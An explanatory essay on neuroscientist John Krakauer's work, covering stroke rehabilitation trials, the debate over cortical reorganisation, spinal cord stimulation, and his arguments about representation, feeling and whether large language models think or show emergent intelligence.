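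That result supports the rule as a description of patients who recover, but less so as a prediction. The researchers could identify the 14 exceptions only after seeing how much they had improved, even though all 108 patients had been selected for signs of a working corticospinal tract. Among the other 94 patients, the rule accounted for 64% of the variation, well below the figures Hope had found suspicious. Krakauer and three of his co-authors had also defended the rule in 2022.

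### Steering a dolphin

Krakauer tried to improve on spontaneous recovery with KATA's dolphin game. The patient moves the weak arm in the air to make a dolphin swim, chase fish, escape attackers and jump. The movements deliberately serve no everyday purpose, because someone practising with a cup can succeed by compensating. The game instead encourages the patient to explore as many normal arm movements as possible.

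The randomised trial SMARTS2 was modelled on research in monkeys. In one experiment, monkeys began training five days after a stroke, retrieved 600 food pellets a day and regained full use of the hand. Patients make only about 30 such movements in a typical therapy session. In SMARTS2, Krakauer, Kitago and colleagues (2021) tried to give people a comparable dose of training, as they report in *Comparing a novel neuroanimation experience to conventional therapy*.

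The researchers screened 4,030 patients in the United States and Switzerland but enrolled only 24, half the number planned. All were within six weeks of a stroke and had Fugl-Meyer scores between 6 and 40. They were randomly assigned to the dolphin game or to conventional occupational therapy, which combined exercises with practice at tasks such as dressing and cooking. Both groups were meant to complete two one-hour sessions each weekday for three weeks, on top of their usual care. In the game group, a robotic support carried the weight of the arm. Therapists sometimes played the game's soundtrack during conventional sessions so that staff assessing the patients nearby could not tell who was getting which treatment.

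The game did no better than conventional therapy. Three days after training ended, the groups' improvements in Fugl-Meyer score differed by 1.3 points, with a standard error of 5.2. The true difference could therefore plausibly have been about ten points in either direction, and the researchers considered seven points clinically important. The trial was too small to show that the treatments were equally good or that one was better. The groups did not differ significantly on any other measure either.

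In a separate, non-randomised comparison, Krakauer and colleagues combined the two groups and matched them with patients from an earlier Dutch trial who had received 30 minutes of arm therapy a day. The SMARTS2 patients improved by 7.3 points more on the Action Research Arm Test, a 57-point test of grasping, gripping, pinching and reaching. They did not improve significantly more on the Fugl-Meyer scale, the main measure in SMARTS2.

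Krakauer and colleagues argued that the extra 7.3 points reflected better control of the arm, since patients in the game group had not practised grasping and so could not have learned to compensate. But the two sets of patients were treated in different countries and years, and people who join a trial requiring two extra hours of therapy a day may differ from those who do not. The gain was also smaller than the 12 points the paper gave as clinically important on that test. Krakauer and colleagues still called the results exciting, and compared the field to removing blood clots from the brain, which failed in three trials in 2013 before succeeding in five by 2015.

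Krakauer also co-invented the technology behind the dolphin game with Omar Ahmad and Promit Roy. MindMaze owns MSquare Healthcare, the company that holds the licence. The game is now an approved medical device called MindPod Dolphin.

ESPRESSo, a larger trial in Auckland, was a better test of the idea. Byblow and colleagues, who included three MindMaze employees, enrolled 64 patients and began treatment within two weeks of the stroke, when the brain should be most responsive. For three weeks, each patient spent an extra 90 minutes every weekday with a therapist, either playing the dolphin game or doing conventional therapy. Again, the game had no advantage on the main measure or any other.

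The comparison with earlier patients was more discouraging than the one in SMARTS2. The researchers matched 54 people who had completed the programme with 54 who had received only usual care at the same hospital. The trial patients had done an average of 902 minutes of active arm therapy, compared with 249 for the usual-care patients. Yet three months after the stroke, the trial patients scored 41.2 on the Action Research Arm Test, while the usual-care patients scored 43.3. The trial patients had gained 20.9 Fugl-Meyer points and the usual-care patients 21.9. This comparison was not randomised either, but it was larger than the one in SMARTS2 and its patients all came from one hospital.

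ESPRESSo does not rule out a benefit from much more training. Its patients were tired and weak, and those playing the game were active for only about half of each session. They did roughly half as much active therapy as the SMARTS2 patients. The trial also had only about half the planned number of participants. Byblow and colleagues suggest that intensive therapy may have to wait until patients are fit enough to do it. That would be a problem for Krakauer's theory, because the period of rapid recovery may be ending by then.

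### Do brain areas take on new functions?

Krakauer worked with Tamar Makin, a Cambridge neuroscientist who studies how the brain represents the body after the loss of a limb, on *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023). They reviewed well-known studies of blindness, deafness, amputation and stroke in which a brain area had supposedly taken on a new function. They accept that people can recover and that brain activity changes, but argue that the brain strengthens or uncovers abilities an area already had, and that the area does not start performing a different kind of computation. They therefore reject the idea that healthy parts of the brain can take over from damaged ones, which doctors often tell patients.

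Amputation is the classic case. The hand and face have neighbouring areas in the part of the cortex that responds to touch. In monkeys that had lost sensation from an arm, researchers found that the hand area responded to touch on the face, and many concluded that the face had taken it over. A related theory held that this takeover causes phantom pain, the pain people feel in a missing limb.

Makin and Krakauer object to how researchers draw such maps. A patch of cortex may respond strongly to the hand and weakly to the face, but researchers who map only the strongest response will label it "hand". Once the hand is gone, the response to the face is the strongest one left, so the label changes to "face" even if the patch responds to the face exactly as before. If that response has grown, existing connections could have become stronger without the patch acquiring a new function.

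Evidence from people with amputations favours this view. In *Reassessing cortical reorganization in the primary sensorimotor cortex following arm amputation*, Makin, Scholz and colleagues (2015) found that phantom pain was unrelated to how much the map had shifted. But like most researchers, they had scanned people only after amputation, so they had to compare those people with others.

In 2025 Hunter Schone, Makin and colleagues published brain scans of three people taken before a planned arm amputation and repeatedly afterwards, for up to five years in one case. The participants moved their fingers before the operation and tried to move their phantom fingers after it. Activity patterns in the hand area stayed much the same, and activity from the lips did not spread into it. The study was small, but it compared each person with their own earlier scans, which removes the main weakness of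 previous studies. The result is strong evidence against a large-scale takeover in adults. It cannot exclude changes too small for a scanner to detect, and it is only limited evidence about stroke, which destroys cortex instead of cutting off its input.

Other researchers continue to describe their findings as reorganisation. *Beyond motor recovery*, a 2026 review of facial paralysis, reports that the affected side's area in the motor cortex grows after damage to the facial nerve, and that the extent of the changes is related to the severity of patients' involuntary facial movements. Defenders of reorganisation can also cite *Cortical Plasticity After Surgical Tendon Transfer in Tetraplegics* (2018). Surgeons had moved the tendon of a muscle that bends the elbow so that paralysed patients could use it to grip. After the patients learned the new movement, activity for that muscle had shifted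 towards the hand area.

Neither finding settles whether Makin and Krakauer are right that no brain area acquires a function it had no capacity for. They accept that an area can grow because existing connections become stronger. In the tendon study, the hand area may have kept controlling grip, but through a different muscle. Part of the disagreement is about the word "reorganisation", which some neuroscientists would use for any lasting change in a map. Refuting the claim about capacity would require evidence of what the area could do before the injury as well as after.

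### Stimulating the spinal cord

If another area of the brain cannot take over control of the arm, an alternative is to make better use of the corticospinal fibres that survive the stroke. Krakauer has worked on this with a group in Pittsburgh led by Marco Capogrosso. Surgeons place two thin electrode leads over the spinal cord in the neck to stimulate sensory fibres from the arm. Those fibres excite the nerve cells that drive the arm muscles, so a weak signal from the brain has more effect. The patient still has to start and direct the movement.

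The group published its first results, from two people with long-standing weakness, in 2023. According to *Expanding Indications for Epidural Spinal Cord Stimulation in Spinal Cord Injury*, a 2026 review, continuous stimulation increased their grip force by 40% and 108% and made their movements 30–40% faster. It also enabled tasks that had been impossible for years, such as eating independently with utensils. Some of the improvement remained after the stimulation stopped.

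de Freitas, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *Spinal Cord Stimulation Immediately Improves Strength, Arm Function and Reduces Spasticity*, reported the completed trial of seven people, who had the leads for four weeks. Their strokes had occurred between two and ten years earlier, and their Fugl-Meyer scores ranged from 15 to 35. Stimulation increased strength by an average of 32%. At the end of the trial, scores with the stimulation on were 6.6 points higher than before surgery, and 5.1 points higher even with it off. Participants had spent only 8.6 hours actively moving the arm. Three of the seven gained better control of the hand and fingers, all of whom still had some corticospinal connection to their finger muscles. There were no serious side effects, although one person became short of breath until the researchers turned the stimulation off.

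The immediate effect is more convincing than the lasting improvement because the researchers compared each person with the stimulation on and off, and the therapist scoring the Fugl-Meyer test did not know which was which. The participants may have known, since the most effective settings often caused tingling. The lasting improvement is harder to interpret because there was no control group. De Freitas and colleagues point out that patients in a trial of a different kind of nerve stimulation gained only 2.4 points from 27 hours of rehabilitation alone, but those were different patients with different treatment.

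Other studies have since begun to examine how the method works and whether it works elsewhere. *Spinal cord stimulation modulates post-synaptic inhibition to improve arm neuromotor control* (Borda, Verma and colleagues, 2026) links the better arm control to changes in how spinal circuits inhibit one another. *Cervical epidural spinal cord stimulation is associated with enhanced voluntary upper-limb muscle activation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study in Taiwan in which patients activated their arm muscles more strongly with stimulation.

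## How did Krakauer come to speak about AI, and what are the arguments?

Krakauer came to questions about thinking partly through patients with locked-in syndrome, in which a stroke in the brainstem paralyses almost the whole body but spares the mind. He points out that such patients can compose entire novels in their heads. He has been a regular guest on the neuroscience podcast Brain Inspired since 2019, and in the episode *BI 182* (2024) he used this example to argue that thinking is more than an elaborate form of motor control.

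Locked-in patients moved normally for years before their strokes, so their cases show only that thought can continue without movement. A researcher could still claim that thought first develops out of movement, and Krakauer needs other arguments against that.

Stroke also supplied an example for his 2017 argument that knowing what causes a behaviour is not the same as understanding it. Neurologists know which injuries will take away a person's language, but this reveals little about how language works, Krakauer told the podcast's host, Paul Middlebrooks (2025), in *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term ‘representation’?*

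### Circuits and populations

In 2021 Krakauer and David Barack, a neuroscientist and philosopher, published "Two views on the cognitive brain". The first view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, explains thinking the way he explained reflexes, through particular neurons and the connections between them. The second is named after John Hopfield, a physicist who showed how a network can store memories in its overall pattern of activity. The Hopfieldian view explains thinking through the activity of whole populations of neurons. Researchers treat a population's activity at any moment as a point in a mathematical space, and a computation as a movement through that space or from one space to another.

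Barack and Krakauer favoured the Hopfieldian view, which they also discussed in Brain Inspired's *BI 113 David Barack and John Krakauer* (2021). In one experiment they cited, monkeys had to remember a sequence of pictures. The activity of the recorded neurons varied in fewer independent ways when the monkeys made mistakes than when they answered correctly. This property of the population, which no single neuron has, helps to explain the mistakes. The wiring still matters, but mainly because it explains how the population comes to behave as it does.

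Some neuroscientists think the contrast between the Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views is too sharp. Lin, Ghosh and colleagues organised a conference session on combining the two, with Barack and Krakauer among the speakers (*Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*, 2023). Krakauer has since become less satisfied with the Hopfieldian account. He told Middlebrooks that a pattern of activity does not make a decision, and that neuroscientists still cannot explain the understanding that sets up the right pattern for a task.

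### What counts as a representation?

"Two views" also set a demanding standard for calling something a representation. It must be about something, it must be able to be wrong, and it must be available when that thing is absent. Cells that respond to a picture of an aeroplane meet this standard only if they can also become active when someone is, for example, planning a flight.

Krakauer discussed what "representation" means with a working group at Trinity College Dublin, whose members include Melanie Mitchell, his co-author on LLMs. In The Transmitter's *What are we talking about?*, the group proposed a catalogue of the term's meanings, ranging from a mere correlation between a neuron and a stimulus to a model of the world that someone can consult when the stimulus is gone. The group saw a similar problem in AI. Parts of an artificial neural network may respond much like cells in a monkey's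 visual cortex, but that does not establish that the network and the monkey represent the world in the same way.

The philosophers Luis Favela and Edouard Machery described experiments to about 800 neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers and asked how confidently they would say that the brain activity represented the stimulus. Many chose the middle of the scale. Neuroscientists were also very reluctant to say that the brain ever misrepresents anything. Favela and Machery concluded that researchers were not distinguishing signs, such as smoke from a fire, from representations that can be wrong, such as a map of a city.

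They later suggested that the vagueness might be useful because it lets people from different fields talk to one another. Krakauer, in *Where did real representations go?*, called this "a sad fate for a concept as deep and important as representation". He complains that the word makes a correlation look like an explanation of thought. Nobody studying the knee-jerk reflex feels the need to say that a sensor in the muscle "represents" its length, but researchers readily use the word when they find the same kind of correlation in the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning.

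The philosopher Rosa Cao, also on Middlebrooks's panel, saw no harm in "representation" having several meanings as long as researchers keep them apart. In machine learning, she said, any activity inside a deep network counts as a representation. Krakauer wanted to use the word much more narrowly. He said a closed laptop contains information, but it does not contain a Word document until someone opens it. Cao replied that the document is there, since the computer can reliably retrieve it. Machery added that a map of Paris buried in his garden would still be a map of Paris.

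Krakauer conceded the point about the map but not about memories, which he thinks the brain stores in some other format until the person recalls them. He called representation "a conscious, overt moment of use". Later in the conversation he accepted that some representations are unconscious, which is hard to reconcile with that definition.

The narrow definition affects his view of AI because, he said, it is what people have in mind when they discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. If a representation has to be conscious, nothing inside an LLM could qualify until someone had shown that the LLM was conscious, so the definition would decide the question before anyone examined the LLM.

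### Why AI may teach more than simple animals

Krakauer told Brain Inspired that he doesn't believe the principles of movement explain everything else, though he would love to, since movement is his own field. He thinks people can deliberately imagine things, an ability that motor control does not require. Someone in a furniture shop can tell that a sofa is too big for the living room at home, and Krakauer sees no way to do this without imagining the room. He finds a hotel room without imagining anything, by following landmarks such as a fire extinguisher, much as a mouse would.

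He says there is no evidence that any other animal can do what the sofa buyer does. Recordings from animals in mazes suggest that their brains pick up the maze's hidden structure, and some researchers infer that the animals imagine possible routes before choosing one. Krakauer accepts the finding but rejects the inference, because a simpler procedure could produce the same behaviour. Because his position depends on a lack of evidence, a better experiment could overturn it.

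He also warns that quite different procedures can produce similar behaviour. An alien watching Pac-Man would see the player and the ghosts chasing each other and might assume they used the same kind of intelligence, but the program that moves the ghosts works nothing like the player's mind. Similar anatomy can also mislead, since feathers both keep birds warm and let them fly. So Krakauer does not expect the study of a worm or a single cell to scale up into an account of human thought.

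In January 2024 Krakauer said that cognitive science, the analysis of tasks and the programming of AI would together do more to explain cognition than studying circuits in simple organisms and extrapolating from them. Some things can be explained without describing the underlying machinery. Understanding why Fermat's Last Theorem is true, for example, requires mathematics but no knowledge of the brain of Andrew Wiles, who proved it. Krakauer thinks this may be partly true of cognition, in which case its principles could be worked out in a machine.

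Researchers had spent years looking for the basis of intelligence in cells and simple animals. Krakauer enjoyed the irony that LLMs, the most impressive AI, turned out to depend on human language, which he regards as a product of human thought.

Krakauer was still sceptical about AGI. He suspected that slow, deliberate reasoning requires consciousness, and that consciousness may require biology. He compared his position to the shape of a dinosaur. He thinks biological detail matters at one end, in stroke, and perhaps at the other, in conscious thought, but that in the broad middle the procedure matters more than the material.

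### The argument from feeling

By September 2024 Krakauer had a more definite argument. Phoboo and Mitchell (2024), in *Nature of Intelligence, Ep. 1*, interviewed him for the Santa Fe Institute's podcast, and he began by separating intelligence from thinking. Before a person lifts an arm to press a lift button, the calf muscle tightens to stop the body tipping forward. Krakauer calls this intelligent, because it achieves a goal and adapts to circumstances, but the person does not think about it. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension". The argument then runs as follows:

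1. Thinking, or deliberation, consists of feeling one's own computations, as when someone working on a maths problem is dismayed to realise that they are stuck.
2. Computers cannot feel.
3. Therefore computers will never deliberate.

Krakauer defends the second premise mostly by saying that he cannot make sense of the alternative. He does not know what it would mean for a computer to be in pain, to be thirsty or to grieve, and calls the idea a category error. On the day of the interview, a friend had phoned him to say that his own younger brother had been shot dead, and had described how physical the grief was. Krakauer said he found it slightly enraging when people treated such feelings as a computation that engineers would soon solve.

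He hedged this conclusion, saying that he did not want to sound dogmatic and was not yet convinced of anything. He also accepted that machines might solve many of the world's problems without comprehension, and that human comprehension might be a dead end. His argument therefore allows for very capable AI but rules out AGI "in its entirety", if that includes thinking as people do.

Mitchell said in the episode that most people in AI would disagree with Krakauer. The usual reply comes from functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. Pain draws attention to an injury, interrupts other activity and teaches an animal to avoid the cause. A functionalist would say that a machine would be in pain if it had a state that did all of this in the right way. A functionalist would also say that feeling one's computations requires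 only the right kind of self-monitoring, which a computer could in principle do.

Krakauer thinks such accounts leave out what pain is like. He told both Middlebrooks and Rutt that pain cannot simply be the firing of C-fibres, nerve fibres that carry pain signals. But functionalists agree with him on this, since they think a creature without C-fibres could also be in pain. If anything, the example weakens the link between pain and a particular biological material. To show that computers cannot feel, Krakauer would need to identify something that feeling requires and that no computer could have, which he has not yet done.

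His first premise is easier to test. He told Rutt that some forms of intelligence may require consciousness, just as feeling pain allows more flexible behaviour than a reflex does. If researchers could name such a task and a machine then performed it, either the machine would be conscious or the task did not need consciousness. In 2024 Krakauer's example of what people can do was a conversation that goes beyond its starting point. By 2026 he was having long arguments with LLMs and found them a little addictive. If he said that LLMs do this without comprehension, he would have to accept that open-ended conversation does not require it.

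### Emergent capability and emergent intelligence

Krakauer made his most detailed published argument about LLMs in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), written with David Krakauer and Mitchell. The paper is about whether researchers are right to describe the abilities of LLMs as emergent, and it does not discuss feeling.

AI researchers often call an ability "emergent" if it appears suddenly as models grow. On one test of adding three-digit numbers, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Other researchers found that some jumps like this become gradual improvements when the scoring gives partial credit.

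Krakauer and colleagues think a jump would not be enough in any case. Their sense of emergence requires coarse-grained variables, a few larger-scale quantities that replace many small details and still predict what the system does. An engineer can predict how water will flow from properties such as its pressure and total mass, without tracking each molecule. They list five conditions and say that the term usually applies when at least some of them hold:

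- Scaling: adding more components produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description.
- Criticality: the system changes abruptly into a new organisation, as water does when it freezes.
- Compression: the system forms a condensed internal model and uses it to work more accurately or efficiently.
- Novel bases: the system discovers a small "alphabet" of elements from which it can build up a much larger set of patterns.
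- Generalisation: abilities that arise from one task help with different ones.

They then distinguish two kinds of system. In a "knowledge-out" system, complex behaviour comes from simple parts that follow simple rules. Quartz, for example, produces a voltage when squeezed because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms are arranged. "Knowledge-in" systems, which include brains, economies and LLMs, absorb their complexity from a complex environment. Training adjusts every parameter of an LLM to fit an enormous amount of human text, so a surprising ability may simply have been learned from that text. To show emergence in such a system, researchers have to look inside it for the coarse-grained variables.

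Researchers did look inside OthelloGPT, a small network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and found that it had formed an internal model of the board. That would be emergence through compression, without the network getting any larger. Krakauer and colleagues call it only a possible example, because a later study described the model as a large "bag of heuristics", which would make it less compact than it first seemed. They also say there is only weak evidence that the network relies on its model of the board to predict moves, although they describe the model as "causally relevant" a few sentences earlier.

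Krakauer and colleagues conclude that LLMs have at best emergent capabilities, and that emergent intelligence is something more. A calculator is capable because it contains many efficient procedures, but it cannot see an analogy between two of them or adapt one into something new. Physicists, by contrast, have applied the inverse-square law to gravity, electric charge, sound and light. Krakauer and colleagues sum up intelligence as "less is more", by which they mean solving many problems quickly with a few ideas and little energy. LLMs seem to them more like "more with more", because they have huge numbers of parameters and use a lot of electricity.

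Their best evidence that understanding makes a difference comes from an experiment in which people and monkeys learned which symbols go together in two different contexts. Both could learn by trial and error, and as they did, a characteristic pattern of activity formed in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory. In people, the pattern could also form within minutes if someone explained the task to them. In *Intelligence*, his slides for the Trinity group, Krakauer similarly describes understanding as a short cut that lets people build skills much faster than evolution or deep learning could.

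According to the 2025 paper, nobody has yet demonstrated this effect of instruction in an LLM. LLMs can take on new tasks from a written explanation without retraining, so the open question, which researchers could test, is whether the explanation reorganises their internal activity in a comparable way.

The demand for economy is harder to assess. If intelligence means doing more with less, a large and expensive system falls short however many problems it solves. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that evolution never selected LLMs for efficiency. A critic could reply that their definition of intelligence includes a feature of human intelligence, which works under tight limits on energy and memory.

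### How the argument stands after 2026

The paper appeared before AI's run of mathematical results in 2026. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture held that if a certain quantity calculated from a polynomial map's derivatives is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

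This weakens two of the paper's suggestions. One was that apparent abilities might depend on memorised examples, but no model could have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody had solved. The other was that LLMs might be most useful where brute force is required. AI's successes also go beyond counterexamples. djbinder's LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026) found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results on the 300 most-discussed open problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

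The results do not settle whether LLMs have emergent intelligence in the paper's sense. A short, elegant answer may come from a long and wasteful search, so the answer alone does not show whether the model used a few general ideas to find it. The evidence would be stronger if a model applied one idea in several fields with little computation, and researchers could identify that idea inside the network. The results also do not weaken the argument from feeling, since Krakauer had already allowed that machines might solve problems without comprehension.

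Research on the internal workings of LLMs bears more directly on the paper. In 2025 Krakauer and colleagues cited Anthropic researchers on the "massive complexity" behind even simple responses. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026) has since reported that a single artificial neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. This makes it more plausible that LLMs contain something like the "alphabet" in the paper's fourth condition. But a list of what the neurons respond to still describes the model at the level of small parts, and Krakauer and colleagues want larger-scale variables that predict what the model will do.

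In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been difficult to achieve, but that translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. The difficulty fits the paper's picture of LLMs as sprawling and hard to simplify. The translations could become the kind of coarse-grained description the paper calls for, if they predict behaviour reliably. They also make it easy to repeat a mistake Krakauer has criticised in neuroscience, that of describing activity in psychological words and then treating the words as a discovery about the mechanism.

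### Claude as a sparring partner

The paper Krakauer was writing with his Santa Fe colleagues is about the cognitive failings of LLMs. In April 2026 he told Rutt that he and Millière had asked Claude, Anthropic's LLM, to suggest interpretations of their data, and that both were struck by how plausible and logical the suggestions were. Krakauer enjoyed the irony of an LLM helping with such a paper. He did not say whether the interpretations were correct.

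Krakauer thought that in some fields AI would probably be a better sparring partner for a scientist than other people within a year. He said he had no intention of retiring, but that he might try to do something else if an AI could interpret his data better than he could and suggest better experiments. He described a feeling of vertigo and said he did not yet know what to think.

None of this contradicts the prediction in the 2025 paper that LLMs would exceed people at many tasks, but it does suggest that he had come to expect more of them. The paper compared LLMs to a calculator, and nobody would retire because a calculator had better scientific intuitions. He also saw LLMs as "a new creature" for neuroscientists and psychologists to study. But he gave young scientists what he admitted was old-fashioned advice, which was to observe something puzzling, form a hypothesis and design an experiment,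 and not to let the technology determine the question.

The paper on LLMs' failings and Krakauer's book on the mind, intelligence and AI for Princeton University Press were both unfinished at the time of the interview. He was working on the book slowly, according to Rutt's biographical note, and in 2024 he had told Phoboo and Mitchell that it was taking much longer than he had expected. Mitchell gave its subtitle as "thinking versus intelligence in animals, machines, and humans".

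Krakauer takes no position on AI risk, alignment or regulation in any of these interviews and papers. He told Brain Inspired in 2024 that humans are the only species that will probably engineer its own extinction, but he was talking about human cognition, which he compared to a cancer. The host responded by bringing up global warming.
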